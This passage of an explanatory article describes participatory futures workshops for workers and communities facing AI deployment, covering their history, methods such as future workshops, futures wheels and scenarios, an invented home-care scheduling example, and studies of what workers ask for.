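# Participatory futures workshops with workers and communities facing AI deployment

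## What is a participatory futures workshop, and why hold one about AI?

A participatory futures workshop is a structured meeting in which people affected by a change imagine possible futures, judge them and propose what to do now. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes one about open-source AI, meaning AI systems that developers publish for others to use and modify. In the first session, participants imagined futures they would like to see in ten years, named the values behind them and decided what place AI had in them. In the second, they turned those futures into action plans under eight headings. In the third, they listed what they still needed to find out, which gave them a research agenda to go with the plans.

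Groups are usually small. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) draws on three workshops about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for people with some independence), which had 8, 6 and 43 participants. The two smaller workshops were for the general public, including students, priests, journalists and retirees, and the largest was for officials, AI experts, companies and campaigning groups. A facilitator, called a "moderator" in many experiments, runs the discussion and can be a person or software.

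Organisers often give participants something to react to, such as a scenario, which is a short, plausible account of how the future might unfold. Participants use it to test choices, not as a forecast. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) describes four scenarios that Danish organisers wrote in the early 1990s about ecological housing in 2010. In one, a Mr Hansen, five minutes from home, uses a mobile phone to call his kitchen and have the freezer pass a ready-made eco-meal to the microwave. Participants criticised all four scenarios from their own experience and used the parts they liked in their own visions. They did not have to pick a favourite or decide which scenario was most likely.

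A design fiction is a story or mock object from an imagined future, made to provoke discussion of a technology. *Let's Talk Futures* (Sanchez, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how people and computers interact, quotes one written as a university ethics board's memo about a study that never happened. In backcasting, which needs no story, the group starts from a future it wants and works back to the steps that would lead there.

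### How it differs from forecasts, focus groups and hearings

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to guide decisions now, whereas forecasting is an attempt to work out which future will come. Pérez-Ortiz (2024) explains in *From Prediction to Foresight* that prediction means estimating where a system is heading from its parts and how they interact, while foresight also covers unlikely outcomes and includes a discussion of which outcomes people would prefer.

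Suppose a hospital is considering software that writes nurses' rotas. A forecaster might estimate how many hours of planning it will save by 2030, and in 2030 somebody can check the estimate. A foresight group would consider three or four possible outcomes, including one in which a nurse given an impossible shift has nobody to complain to, and ask what the hospital should put in the contract today. What happens by 2030 won't show whether the group was right, which is one reason these exercises are hard to evaluate.

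Several other kinds of meeting can look similar to a participatory futures workshop. In a focus group, researchers collect experiences and opinions, then interpret them themselves. *A New Era of Care*, a series of reports on AI in home care, used focus groups to learn what care workers had experienced and what they needed. In a user test, someone tries out a product while the testers watch where she gets stuck, and nobody discusses whether her workplace should have the product at all. In *Co-operative Design*, a keynote paper from 2000, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues complained that usability laboratories had little effect on design because the people in them mostly evaluated things and rarely worked with designers and users.

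At a public hearing, an authority presents a plan and residents respond to it. Danish local authorities, for instance, must by law send a plan out for comment before making the final decision. In a civic assembly, also called a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lottery hear evidence, deliberate and vote on recommendations. The lottery makes an assembly more representative of a population than a workshop of volunteers, but assemblies are expensive. In *Our futures*, a guide from the British innovation foundation Nesta, Ramos, Sweeney and colleagues (2019) doubt for that reason that assemblies alone can involve large numbers of people in thinking about the future.

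Futures workshops overlap with other participatory methods. Assembly members can work through scenarios before they vote, and the Danish scenario workshops set aside time for voting. In practice, an event can reasonably be called a futures workshop if participants leave with their own vision of the future and some steps towards it, rather than only comments on someone else's vision.

### Where the idea came from

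The best-known method of this kind is the future workshop, which has phases of critique, fantasy and implementation. Robert Jungk developed it with friends and tried it out through the 1970s, and in 1981 he and his student assistant Norbert Müllert published the first book about it. JBZ (2019), the library in Salzburg that bears Jungk's name, counts him among the founders of futurology and the pioneers of the anti-nuclear movement. According to Bayer (2026), in *Transformatives Lernen durch die Methode „Zukunftswerkstatt“ nach Robert Jungk*, he noticed through his activism that people often criticised a situation but went no further.

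Another disappointment came in Vienna. Schwendinger (2012), in *Zukunftswerkstätten*, tells how Jungk asked people in the city centre what they hoped for from the future and heard about new cars, bigger flats and washing machines. He had wanted to hear about politics. He came to think that people had more in them than advertising had taught them to ask for, and that a habit of deferring to experts kept them quiet. The workshops were to bring every interested citizen into decisions that politicians, experts and planners otherwise kept to themselves. (This history comes largely from friends of the method: the Jungk library published Schwendinger's paper, and Bayer works there.)

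Stewart-Halevy, in *News from Nowhere*, dates the start of Scandinavian trade unions' work with researchers to 1970, when computer scientists, social researchers and off-duty workers studied how automation was affecting jobs in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories. This work led to participatory design, which Bødker and Kyng (2018), in *Participatory Design that Matters*, describe as a tool for workers and unions to influence what happened when management brought computers onto the shop floor.

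The Utopia project, which the Nordic graphic workers' unions started in 1981, shows how this work was done. Union members laid out newspaper pages on simulated equipment, including wooden mice and a cardboard laser printer, so they could say concretely what they wanted from machines that were just arriving. A Swedish newspaper piloted part of the resulting system. Bødker and colleagues, who all worked on the project, thought the software mattered less than what the union members had learned. By the end, the members knew at least as well as their employers what the new technology could do and what to demand of it.

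By 2000 the Scandinavian researchers had added future workshops to their methods, and their own role had changed. "We have become more of designers than of politicians," Bødker and colleagues wrote. Walter Spielmann, then head of the Jungk library, told Schwendinger that future workshops had changed in a similar way. Groups used to question who held power, but now they mostly looked for practical improvements to their own daily situation. A workshop about AI can take either approach. The group can discuss whether a call centre should use software to score its staff at all, or how to make the scores easier to read. Whoever sets the opening question largely decides which of these the group discusses.

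Planners and governments took up related methods. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body for technology assessment (studying a technology's likely effects on society to guide politicians and the public), held its housing workshops in four towns and districts in 1992. Each workshop brought together a group of 20 to 25 residents, local policy-makers, business people and experts. The results went into a national plan for urban ecology, and the environment ministry carried out part of it. Andersen and Jæger admit that nobody monitored long-term changes in the four communities.

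By 2019 Nesta was using the name "participatory futures" for a much wider range of methods, including games, theatre and exhibitions as well as workshops. Ramos and colleagues open with an event for Hawai'i's state planning office, where futures researchers turned four hotel rooms into four versions of the year 2060. In one room participants listened to the head of a company negotiating to buy an island. In another they sat on the floor and worked out how to feed the largest island.

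### Where people meet AI

AI reaches people locally in three main settings. The first is work. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers, who may not know it is there. Solano-Kamaiko and Tan found that home care workers were unaware that AI was already used in their jobs, mainly in systems that agencies had adopted to match workers to shifts. When they discussed it, the workers worried that they would be blamed for the AI's mistakes and have to prove it wrong themselves.

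People who use public services often have even less choice, since there is no other housing office to go to. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) examines an algorithm that scored homeless people to prioritize them for help. Frontline workers had seen it make errors that could do real harm, but they often felt unable to correct them, partly because the people running the system deliberately hid how it worked from them.

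The third setting is physical infrastructure, above all data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Nearby residents may never use the AI, but they get a building site, a large new customer for the local electricity supply and often the water supply, and perhaps some jobs and tax revenue. A workshop for them needs different material from one for shift workers, because they have to discuss land, electricity and money rather than a system they use.

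In all of these settings, an employer, a public agency or a technology company chooses the system or the site and signs the contract, and the supplier answers to whoever pays. Workers, clients and neighbours are not parties to the deal. Before the purchase they have little to look at, and the terms may be confidential. Afterwards the money is committed, so objecting looks like asking to waste it. AI can also be added to software that an organisation bought years ago, with no obvious moment to consult anyone. Ramos and colleagues observe more generally that public engagement may come only after the key decisions. This evidence comes from case studies and practitioners' observations, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

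The Danish organisers dealt with the problem by choosing topics on which participants could still have some influence. A late workshop on AI can do the same by focusing on deployment norms, which are rules or settled expectations about whether, where and under what conditions an AI system may be used. For example, a council that has already bought a scoring tool can still decide who may override a score, and whether a score alone can be grounds for refusing someone help. The council should tell participants at the start what it has already decided, so that they don't spend the day designing an alternative to the tool it has bought.

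### What the workshops are supposed to achieve

People who promote these workshops claim that they bring out knowledge specialists lack, give affected people a fair say, and leave people better able to act. Promoters tend not to distinguish these three claims, but any of them could be true while the others are false, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The claim about knowledge goes back to Jungk, who believed that everyday experience made everyone at least as competent as the experts in some areas. It points to a weakness in expert processes, in which specialists produce a risk assessment, forecast or policy draft without the people affected. Frontline workers caught the housing algorithm's errors, which makes the claim plausible.

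Sanchez and colleagues reviewed how research on human-computer interaction treats the future. They read the introductions, discussions and conclusions of 2,621 of the field's most cited papers from 2008 to 2023, all of which used words such as "the future" or "visions". Only 205 papers, about 8 per cent, described a future in any depth. Another 259 mentioned one in passing, typically in a sentence or two about the good the researchers' own device would do. Most of the 205 started from a technology and extended it a short way forward, and few gave a concrete time frame such as five or ten years. The number of in-depth descriptions grew over the period, and many questioned the field's usual assumptions.

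The review covers influential academic papers, not the risk assessments that companies or governments write, and it gives no direct evidence on whether workers or residents would do better. Some of them struggled too. In one study quoted in the review, students could not imagine a future technology in a world without racism. Researchers who work with scenarios don't always ask other people to help make them. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reports that 20 of 59 works used a workshop to generate theirs. Testing the claim about knowledge properly requires running a workshop and an expert process on the same system, comparing the two lists of concerns, and checking whether the extra items on the workshop's list were real and important, since some new ideas are wrong.

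A workshop can give people a fair say without producing any new facts, so fairness has to be judged separately. The evidence includes who came and who stayed away, who did the talking, and whether anyone with power had to respond. It also includes signs of facilitation bias, which is a change in the results caused by how organisers frame, run or write up a workshop rather than by what participants think. After their own fairly successful project, Andersen and Jæger wrote that the major challenge was to make politicians listen to the outcome.

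Testing the claim about capacity requires measuring it before and after a workshop, preferably with a comparison group, and then tracking what participants did in the following months. Little of this evidence exists. Bayer, who runs future workshops and believes in them, writes that research has yet to show whether, and under what conditions, they lastingly change how participants see things. Ramos and colleagues reviewed more than 300 cases of participatory futures and called the evidence base "sketchy" and much of the literature descriptive.

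Organisers often judge a workshop's effects by a questionnaire at the end of the day. In *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026), participants are asked to rate statements such as that the workshop broadened their imagination of future technologies, or that they can apply the experience to their future life or actions. People who have just enjoyed an afternoon together are likely to agree. Nesta's guide mentions one longer follow-up, from Japan, where residents had helped with planning by playing people who live there 45 years from now. According to the professor who invented the method, a survey six months later found that it had changed how they thought.

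## How is such a workshop run, step by step?

Most participatory futures workshops use sticky notes, a large wall and coloured dots for voting. The methods differ mainly in their starting point, which may be a complaint about the present, a planned change, a future people want or the first line of a story. The instructions come from practitioners' handbooks, and the accounts of real workshops come from the people who ran them. This evidence shows how the methods work but not which works best.

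### The future workshop

To prepare, a facilitator and whoever commissioned the workshop first agree on the question it will address and whom to invite. According to Bayer, a thorough future workshop usually takes one day, with two facilitators and at most 20 to 25 participants. A short one takes four hours, and workshops lasting several days have almost died out because organisers lack the time and money. *Future Workshop*, a teaching guide from Aalborg University, gives a higher limit of 50 to 60 people and describes a three-hour version.

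On the day, the facilitators explain the question and any unfamiliar words. They keep this short and don't lecture, because the workshop should draw on what participants already know. They also announce three rules: everything is important, everyone gets to speak, and somebody writes everything down.

In the critique phase, participants list what is wrong with the present situation, and nobody may dispute anyone else's complaint. The group sorts the complaints into themes. Each person then sticks three or more dots on the ones that matter most, which leaves two to four problem areas.

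The fantasy phase starts with turning each of those problems into its opposite. After a warm-up exercise, participants describe a world in which those opposites are true, ignoring money, law and practicality. They may ask each other to clarify an idea but may not object to it. In Aalborg's version, they vote again at the end.

In the implementation phase, the group returns to critical thinking and asks whether anyone has already tried its favourite ideas and what might get in the way. It then picks one or more ideas and works out practical steps. Aalborg University recommends ending with a written record that names the people responsible for following up. This matters because, as Bayer notes, the facilitators can rarely stay on to help.

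The method works well when people know the problem at first hand. Bayer found it harder in schools, where she ran workshops on making the school more sustainable. The classes had attended a session on the climate crisis about a week earlier but had already forgotten much of it. Pupils joked instead of criticising their school until a teacher encouraged them to speak. In another workshop, teachers' long experience of bureaucratic obstacles hindered the whole process. Facilitators also sometimes have to cut off a good debate to get through all three phases. A workshop about AI at work could easily run into all of these problems, since staff may never have seen the software and may be sitting next to their manager.

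### An invented example: a day on home-care visits

In this invented example, a council plans to buy software that decides which care worker visits which client, when and for how long. Before signing a contract, it invites eight care workers, five clients and five relatives of clients to a day-long workshop on the plan. Numbers in brackets mark where the organisers make a choice.

The council suggests the question "How can we get the most from scheduling software?" The two facilitators change it to "How should we schedule home-care visits from next year?", so that the group can ask for less software, or none (choice 1). They invite more clients and relatives than care workers, and they keep managers out of the room until the afternoon (choice 2). They open with a ten-minute description of the software, which they wrote themselves because the supplier's slides read like an advertisement. They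 also explain that the council has fixed the budget but has not signed a contract (choice 3).

In the critique phase, everyone spends 15 minutes writing complaints on cards, alone and in silence, so that the most confident speakers don't set the subject (choice 4). Participants then read their cards aloud, and the facilitators sort the cards into five themes and name each theme (choice 5). Everyone gets three dots, 54 in all, and may put no more than one on any theme (choice 6).

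| Theme | Sample cards | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough time | "The rota says it takes no time to drive between two villages." "If somebody has fallen, I'm late for the rest of the day." | 17 |
| A different face each time | "I never know who is coming through the door." "Mum won't wash for a stranger." | 14 |
| Nobody to ring | "When no one turns up I ring three numbers and get three answering machines." | 11 |
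| Being tracked | "My phone knows where I eat my sandwiches." | 7 |
| Unpaid gaps | "I sit in the car for forty minutes and nobody pays me." | 5 |

How the facilitators sort the cards affects the vote. A card with the words "They ring me if I stay too long" could go under "time" or "tracking". If the facilitators had put all the tracking cards under "time", nobody reading the results would know that care workers minded being watched.

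The number of themes taken forward also matters. Seven of the eight care workers put a dot on tracking, but no client or relative did, so it came fourth. Taking three themes forward would drop it, but the facilitators take four (choice 7). Unpaid gaps, which only care workers voted for, go into the record, but nobody works on them in the afternoon.

After lunch the group turns each of the four complaints into its opposite, so that "Nobody to ring" becomes "Someone always answers". The facilitators ask everyone to imagine a perfect week in 2032 and don't mention software (choice 8). Four small groups take one theme each. The first imagines a spare hour in every shift that goes to whoever needs it, and has the care team plan the week around a kitchen table, without a computer. The second lets clients choose their care workers from photographs. The third puts a brass bell in every kitchen, which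 rings in an office where somebody is always awake. The fourth, on tracking, draws a map that shows care workers where the managers are.

At three o'clock a council manager joins for the implementation phase to answer questions about law, money and staffing (choice 9). The bell becomes a telephone line, and the kitchen table becomes a weekly meeting. The photographs don't survive. The manager says there are too few staff for clients to choose from, which nobody in the room can check, and one care worker says she doesn't want people picking her by her looks. By half past four the group has this list:

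1. The software drafts the rota, and the care team can change it at a weekly meeting before it goes out.
2. The rota includes real travel times and a free half-hour in each shift for visits that overrun.
3. Each client has a named team of no more than five care workers.
4. During visiting hours, a person answers the telephone and has the authority to change the rota.
5. The software records a care worker's location only at the start and end of a visit, and managers do not use the records for discipline.
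6. The group did not agree on whether a client may refuse a particular care worker. Most clients and relatives wanted this, and most care workers did not.

A care worker and a client's daughter agree to take the list to the council's care committee. The facilitators keep the sixth item in their write-up, even though leaving it out would make the group look more united, and they send the draft to all 18 participants before the council sees it (choice 10). The list is not binding, and making it part of a contract or policy takes further work.

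Nearly all the complaints were about the old rota, because the method requires participants to work from experience and the group had none with the new system. Nobody asked what the council would do if the supplier doubled its price, or whether software that learns from past rotas would keep giving short visits to the people who had always had them.

### The futures wheel

To make a futures wheel, the group writes the change in the middle of a large sheet, asks what would follow directly from it, and puts the answers in a ring around it. When that ring is complete, the group asks what each answer would lead to and writes the results in a second ring, and so on outwards. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide from Britain's Government Office for Science, suggests at least six people and 90 minutes for one wheel. In its version, the rings also represent time, from one year near the centre to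 between five and 20 years at the edge.

The invented council could put "software schedules the visits" in the middle. The first ring might include "fewer people in the office", the second "nobody at the office knows the clients", and the third "when the software fails, nobody can write a rota by hand", a consequence people rarely reach by listing complaints.

The method is weak because each ring depends on guesses in the previous one. If each link in a chain has a 50% chance of happening, a consequence in the third ring has only a one-in-eight chance of coming about by that route, yet it gets as much space on the page as one in the first. A wheel also leaves out what people want, so organisers usually supplement it.

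The Global AI Dialogues, a series led by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, built a day-long workshop around a wheel. The series ran in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia between July and December 2024. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) reports 284 participants, while *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) reports 288. Some groups discussed facial processing (software that analyses faces) and others discussed generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The organisers combined exercises from futures studies and design with technology assessment.

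Hohendanner and colleagues describe the generative AI workshops in Nigeria (30 people), Japan (23) and Germany (23). The workshops lasted six hours in Nigeria and Germany, and three and a half in Japan. Participants worked in groups of four to seven, each with a facilitator who had taken a two-hour training session and had a written guide to every step. To get used to the technology, each group used AI to write and illustrate a greeting card about its city. Each group then read short summaries of mostly local news, including reports of failed projects, and chose education, public services, or arts and culture as its subject. Ten of the 14 groups chose education.

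Each subject came with a question, such as what would happen if personal AI learning companions became the new standard in education. The group put its question at the centre of a wheel with four rings. When ideas began to run out, the facilitator handed out cards about known risks of generative AI. Each participant then had three or four votes for the consequences most worth discussing, and participants rated the chosen ones for likelihood and severity.

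In the last part of the day, groups agreed on an aim and mapped who would benefit, who should act, who might obstruct them and who could lose out. They completed a prepared sentence about a future in which they had achieved the aim, then worked back from it to the measures needed. Participants left with a ranked set of risks and a plan, which is more than a wheel alone produces. This is a lot to fit into six hours, and harder still to fit into three and a half.

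All 14 groups included generative AI in the future they wanted. Hohendanner and colleagues find this noteworthy because they had deliberately told the groups on the worksheet that they could leave it out. But each group had begun by making something with AI, and its wheel had started from a future in which AI was already established. The participants had also volunteered for a day on the subject, and most already viewed AI rather positively. Experiments that vary the framing can separate these influences better than one series of workshops can.

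### Visioning and backcasting

In visioning, the group starts by describing a future it would like. GO-Science suggests a group of six to ten or more and a session of two to three hours. After a 20-minute introduction, participants spend 40 minutes describing success as if they had already achieved it. They then take an hour to compare that future with today and list the steps needed to reach it, and half an hour to present the result.

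Backcasting works out the steps in more detail. In *Backcasting* (2024), a worksheet that goes with the toolkit, facilitators line a wall with paper to make a timeline, and participants add key changes to it. The group starts at the future end and works back to today, asking at each step what had to happen just before. This produces an action plan with dates. GO-Science advises including events outside the group's control, and leaving them out would make the plan look easier than it is.

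*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* describes a workshop for which 75 people registered. After a day of talks and panels, participants spent the next day in groups of seven to nine, which the organisers had mixed by sector and background and kept together for all three sessions. The first prompt asked them to imagine that ten years had passed and to "picture the world you want to live in". The groups wanted many of the same things: shared prosperity, social justice, human connection, democratic control of AI, personal choice and a healthy environment.

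Participants seemed to agree in the first session, and their differences appeared when they moved on to actions. One group wrote that openness was "compulsory" but also that systems should be closed "when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Some proposals would protect open-source developers from legal trouble, while others would make developers liable for harm they could have foreseen. Participants seldom argued about these conflicts openly, and the researchers found most of them by comparing proposals that would be hard to combine. Participants may therefore have left thinking they agreed.

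The organisers did not push for consensus because they thought it would suppress minority views, though they also write that they had at first expected the visions to converge. The researcher who led the analysis had also helped lead the workshop, and she discussed her interpretation with co-authors who had taken part. Their involvement helped them understand what people meant, but it also gave them a stake in the event's success. Differences in technical knowledge frustrated some participants, and groups occasionally kept the discussion less technical so that everyone could follow. The participants were specialists, 41 of the 75 from universities, so the workshop demonstrates the method well but can't show what residents or workers want.

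### Four futures from two uncertain drivers

In visioning, a group chooses the future it wants. But a council might plan for plenty of staff and then find that nobody applies. In scenario building, the group prepares for such outcomes by describing several possible futures, including some that nobody would choose.

The best-known version starts with drivers, the trends and forces changing the subject. In a preliminary session of about two hours, participants list drivers and place each on a grid by how important it is and how certain its outcome is. They keep those that are both important and uncertain, ideally at least ten.

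In the main workshop, small groups turn each of these drivers into an axis with opposite outcomes at its ends, such as high, steady productivity growth and low, fluctuating growth. They sort the axes into two categories, perhaps technological and social, and everyone votes for the most important axis in each. Crossing the two winning axes gives four quarters, each a different future. Groups of four to eight spend 15 minutes on each quarter, writing down how people there would work, shop, travel or vote and adding to what earlier groups wrote. They then name the four futures and discuss which surprised them. Afterwards, somebody writes up the futures as stories.

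GO-Science recommends at least eight to 12 people and four to five hours, or six hours online, though the timetable in *Scenarios* (2024), its worksheet for facilitators, adds up to three hours and 20 minutes. The worksheet warns against giving a positive name to the future you prefer and a negative one to the future you don't. This is hard to avoid. For a project on how British society might change by 2050, GO-Science crossed economic growth and technical progress with social cohesion and trust in institutions. One of the resulting futures is called "Atomised Society", which few people would want to live in.

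If the invented council used this method, one axis could be whether many or few people want to work in care, and the other whether families trust software with personal matters. The council could then test its plan against all four futures. In a future with few care workers and little trust, for instance, a rule that a person must answer the telephone would be more valuable but harder to keep. GO-Science describes this test as a separate exercise of up to two hours for up to 16 people, who judge whether each policy would still work, need changing or become redundant.

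Four futures are easy to remember, and having four stops people from planning for only one. But the method leaves out the question of which future participants want, and anything outside the two chosen axes gets little attention. If the axes tend to move together, two of the four futures will make little sense. In workshops on AI, the seemingly obvious axis "how widely organisations adopt AI" can also mislead participants. For a council deciding whether to buy a system, adoption is its own decision, and the axis makes it look like something outside the council's control.

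The facilitator also has a lot of influence. The worksheet suggests putting one sample idea in each quarter before the groups begin, and a group with 15 minutes to fill a sheet may well follow the sample.

### Stories, models and acted scenes

Some people find axes and timelines off-putting but can easily say what happens next in a story. In story completion, the facilitator supplies the opening and participants write the rest. The first two workshops in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, both for the general public, used openings in which the narrator wakes up to find that an AI agent has done something "extraordinary" or "awful". Participants then built models of agents from Lego, Play-Doh, magazine cuttings and office supplies, and described the good and bad effects their agents might have on the communities they had in mind.

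The 14 people at these workshops produced 14 models, each with its own story and uses. Like the mock objects of design fiction, the models gave people something to talk about before anyone had built the real thing. Offering both a good and an awful opening also made it easier to imagine failure. But neither opening invited a story in which nobody had an agent.

The researchers began with an introduction to AI that included good and bad examples, since terms such as "agent" can mean different things to different people. They admit that, because some of them came from a computer science department, they were not objective and could have nudged participants without meaning to.

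The second difficulty was working out what to do with a Play-Doh agent. The researchers held the third workshop, with officials and specialists, to address this. Five groups each received two or three of the models and a workbook drawn from the earlier sessions. They placed the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 by when they thought such an agent could be in use. They also judged whether it would work, suggested improvements and listed what government and industry would have to provide.

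Each workshop had new participants, so the people who made the models were not there to explain them. The researchers think the makers would have benefited from hearing the discussion. The experts might have benefited too, since a model of an agent can represent a need that its maker never wrote down.

In an acted scenario, participants step into the story. Ramos and colleagues describe an elaborate example, the four hotel rooms of the Hawai'i event. In one, people lived happily under water after a dramatic rise in sea level. Even that room drew on research, including interviews with scientists at the state university. Officials, academics, civil society groups and native Hawaiians took part, and some thanked the organisers for "helping them feel the future".

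A cheaper version is to act out a scene with two chairs and a telephone. One participant plays a client who has just spilled her soup, and another plays a care worker whose screen shows that the next visit starts in four minutes. The group watches what the care worker does, then discusses what the software should have allowed. Acting brings out practical details that people forget to mention in discussion, as the wooden mice and cardboard printer did in the Utopia project. But some people hate performing, and acting can give a vivid scene more weight than a duller but more likely one.

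Claims about the effects of such events need care. Ramos and colleagues attribute a Hawaiian law of July 2012, which encourages cooperation on climate change, to the event. A state law normally has many causes, and they don't explain how they separated the event's influence from the others.

### The methods compared

Organisers can combine these methods, as the Global AI Dialogues did. Not every step needs a meeting, since researchers have also collected written scenarios from large samples of people. The sizes and times in the table are practitioners' advice, except those for stories and models, which come from the AI agent workshops.

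| Method | Starts from | Usual size and time | Product | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future workshop | Complaints about the present | Up to 20–25 people; one day, or 3–4 hours in short form | A few projects or demands, with people to follow them up | Problems that participants know at first hand | Can miss the risks of technology that nobody has used yet |
| Futures wheel | A planned change | At least 6 people; 90 minutes | A map of direct and indirect consequences | Finding side effects | Outer rings are guesses built on guesses |
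| Visioning and backcasting | A future the group wants | 6–10 people or more; 2–3 hours for the vision | A vision and a timeline of steps | Agreeing on a direction, then finding conflicts over how to get there | Visions can be so general that everyone agrees with them |
| Scenarios from two drivers | Two important uncertainties | At least 8–12 people; 4–5 hours, plus a session on drivers | Four written futures | Testing a plan against surprises | Doesn't ask what people want, and neglects other drivers |
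| Design fiction and story completion | An opening line or a mock object | 6 and 8 people in the AI agent workshops; no standard time | Stories and models | People who don't know the technical vocabulary | Hard to turn into requirements for a real system |
| Acted scenarios | A staged situation | No standard size or time | Reactions, and notes on what people did | Practical details and feelings | Elaborate staging is costly, and vivid scenes can distort judgement |

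## What do workers ask for when they imagine AI in their jobs?

Workers in futures workshops seldom ask for a workplace without AI, and many would happily let it do their paperwork. They mostly ask for a say in how their employer uses AI and for a person to be involved in any decision that could lead to someone losing their job. The evidence comes from a few small studies, mainly of office workers and business students, and from workshops that trade unions and a European advisory body held for their own planning. None of the workshops used a representative sample of workers.

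### When the boss sends a clone

Some company bosses already use AI copies of themselves to present financial results or answer staff. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked managers and workers what would happen if this became common. The copies, which the researchers call manager clone agents, learn from a manager's messages and past decisions, imitate the manager's style and do part of the job.

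The researchers held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers, aged 24 to 45, from fields such as technology, design, media, healthcare and government. Each workshop brought together three to five people, including both managers and workers. Participants first described occasions when a manager's presence or absence had made a real difference to their work, then imagined the same occasions with a clone in the manager's place. They spent 15 minutes turning one of these into a design fiction. The others responded to each story as if they worked in it, and the session ended with a discussion of what clones should and shouldn't do.

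Workers may hold back in front of managers, so the researchers gave everyone a turn to speak, varied who went first and encouraged workers to challenge the managers' ideas.

Both groups wanted to hand many tasks to clones, such as approving invoices, expense claims, leave and timesheets. Several workers said they hesitated to bother a manager who was always travelling or in meetings, and they could go to a clone instead. One had struggled to explain her visa to her manager, who then had to explain it to his own manager and to human resources. A clone could remember the details and pass them on. Another worker looked forward to leaving the clone talking in the background with his camera off.

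Their objections were mostly about blame and contact. A worker who revised something on the clone's advice expected to be "the one who takes the fall" if it went wrong. A manager worried that he would come back from a trip and be blamed for things his clone had said. Workers also needed their managers to notice them. One said the weekly update and a casual chat were her chance to show what she had achieved, which she would need for a promotion. Some managers planned to spend the time they saved getting to know their own superiors. In one manager's story, he ends up unable to remember the names or faces of his new staff.

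The two sides also disagreed about particular tasks. A vice-president thought a clone could completely take over the induction of new staff because the work was repetitive. A worker early in her career thought that was exactly when a newcomer needed a real person. Another worker wanted to know why an AI made its decisions and what data it collected about staff. A manager wanted tighter limits on what a clone could reveal, since workers might panic if it told them the company was short of cash.

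When the conversation turned to refusal, a manager and a worker both expected companies to replace anyone who openly said no with someone more willing. A third participant thought it would depend on bargaining power, and that workers with scarce skills could refuse successfully. Workers still set out conditions they would consider fair:

- A person must review decisions about hiring, firing and promotion.
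- Workers must know the reasons for an AI's decisions and what data it collects about them.
- They must be able to appeal, with help from a third party or a union.
- They should have some power of veto, and a protected right to ask for a human in certain conversations.

Hu and colleagues illustrate most of these conditions with a quote from one participant each and don't count how many others agreed, so the list covers the range of demands well but is weak evidence of how common each one is. The researchers' own recommendations go further. For example, they want workers to be able to keep clones out of appraisals without asking a manager each time. These recommendations aren't evidence of what workers want.

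Some of the fiction was much bolder than the demands. In one story, while the manager is away, a team questions his clone, uncovers a series of his mistakes and gets him demoted. In another, a worker figures out "Georgebot's" goal, exploits this to get his team more money, and moves to another company with AI bosses, where he plans to keep embezzling. One worker said she would support anything that weakened the hierarchy between leaders and workers.

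Hu and colleagues nevertheless found that participants struggled to imagine a workplace organised differently, and they recommend workers-only sessions for future research. One likely reason for the difficulty is that managers were present. Another is that the exercise, like the Global AI Dialogues, started from a future in which the technology was already common, although the researchers allowed stories of resistance.

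### Two employers in one day

People can also try out a future instead of writing about it. For *Triangulating on Possible Futures*, Salovaara and Vahvelainen (2025) built two versions of the same AI tool, one designed to help the worker and the other to learn the worker's job. Each participant used both versions alone with a researcher, so this was a user study and not a workshop.

The 13 participants belonged to business and entrepreneurship groups at Aalto University in Finland, and their average age was about 25. They imagined themselves as freelancers five to ten years from now, working for one investment adviser in the morning and another in the afternoon. For each adviser, they read 18 short news items and judged whether each would push a company's share price up or down. A fake AI gave its prediction with a short explanation, and the researchers had deliberately made the prediction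 wrong for three items in each set.

At a company called Invezterr, participants read the news in any order, kept private notes and asked for the AI's opinion when they wanted it. They could also compare results with colleagues. At Stockify, the AI's opinion was on the screen from the start. Participants earned points for correcting it and explaining why, which trained the AI to work without them.

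Participants liked Invezterr better. Their attitude to using the system averaged 5.52 on a seven-point scale at Invezterr and 4.79 at Stockify. Nine felt they had a lot of control over the situation at Invezterr, compared with four at Stockify. They found the task about equally significant at both companies, and 12 of the 13 saw working with the AI as an opportunity rather than a threat, even at the company that hoped to replace them. Some enjoyed Stockify's points, and one participant thought the points might have led to more effort there.

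The result on control is weaker than it looks. By the paper's calculation, a gap that large would appear by chance about 3 times in 100 if the two systems made no real difference. The exact version of the same test, which is more reliable with so few people, gives at least 6 in 100.

The companies also differed in how they regarded their workers. The introduction told participants that one company considered its workers a valuable asset, while the other needed them to correct mistakes until there were none left, so participants may simply have preferred the nicer employer. They also had no wages at stake, and people who study business may be unusually comfortable with the pursuit of efficiency.

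Their behavior may be more informative than their ratings. At Stockify, many tried not to look at the AI's opinion until they had formed their own, because they were afraid it would bias them. Others used it as a summary of the article. A workplace could easily accommodate both by letting staff choose when the AI's opinion appears.

### Lower-paid and closely monitored work

A freelance analyst can turn down a client, and a programmer with rare skills may be able to refuse to deal with a clone. A hotel cleaner who is assigned each room through her phone has far fewer options, so she may want different things.

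In 2023 Spektor and colleagues published hospitality workers' ideas for adapting algorithmic management, and other researchers have designed alternatives with gig drivers, who get their work through an app. These projects begin with software that the workers already know well, which makes their ideas practical. However, adapting a system is a narrower task than asking whether the job should have one.

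The Worker as Futurist project paid Amazon workers to write speculative fiction. Paying them makes sense because people who work long shifts can't easily give up their evenings. Someone who writes at home also doesn't have to read the story aloud to a manager. But such a project will mostly attract people who like to write, and their stories are harder to compare with what other workers want than a list of demands would be.

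Workers on both sides of the pay gap seem to fear being blamed for an AI's mistakes. The home care workers, as described earlier, raised this fear when discussing AI in general. Neither group was large, but the office workers in the clone workshops raised it separately, when discussing an imaginary clone.

### What unions have done with foresight

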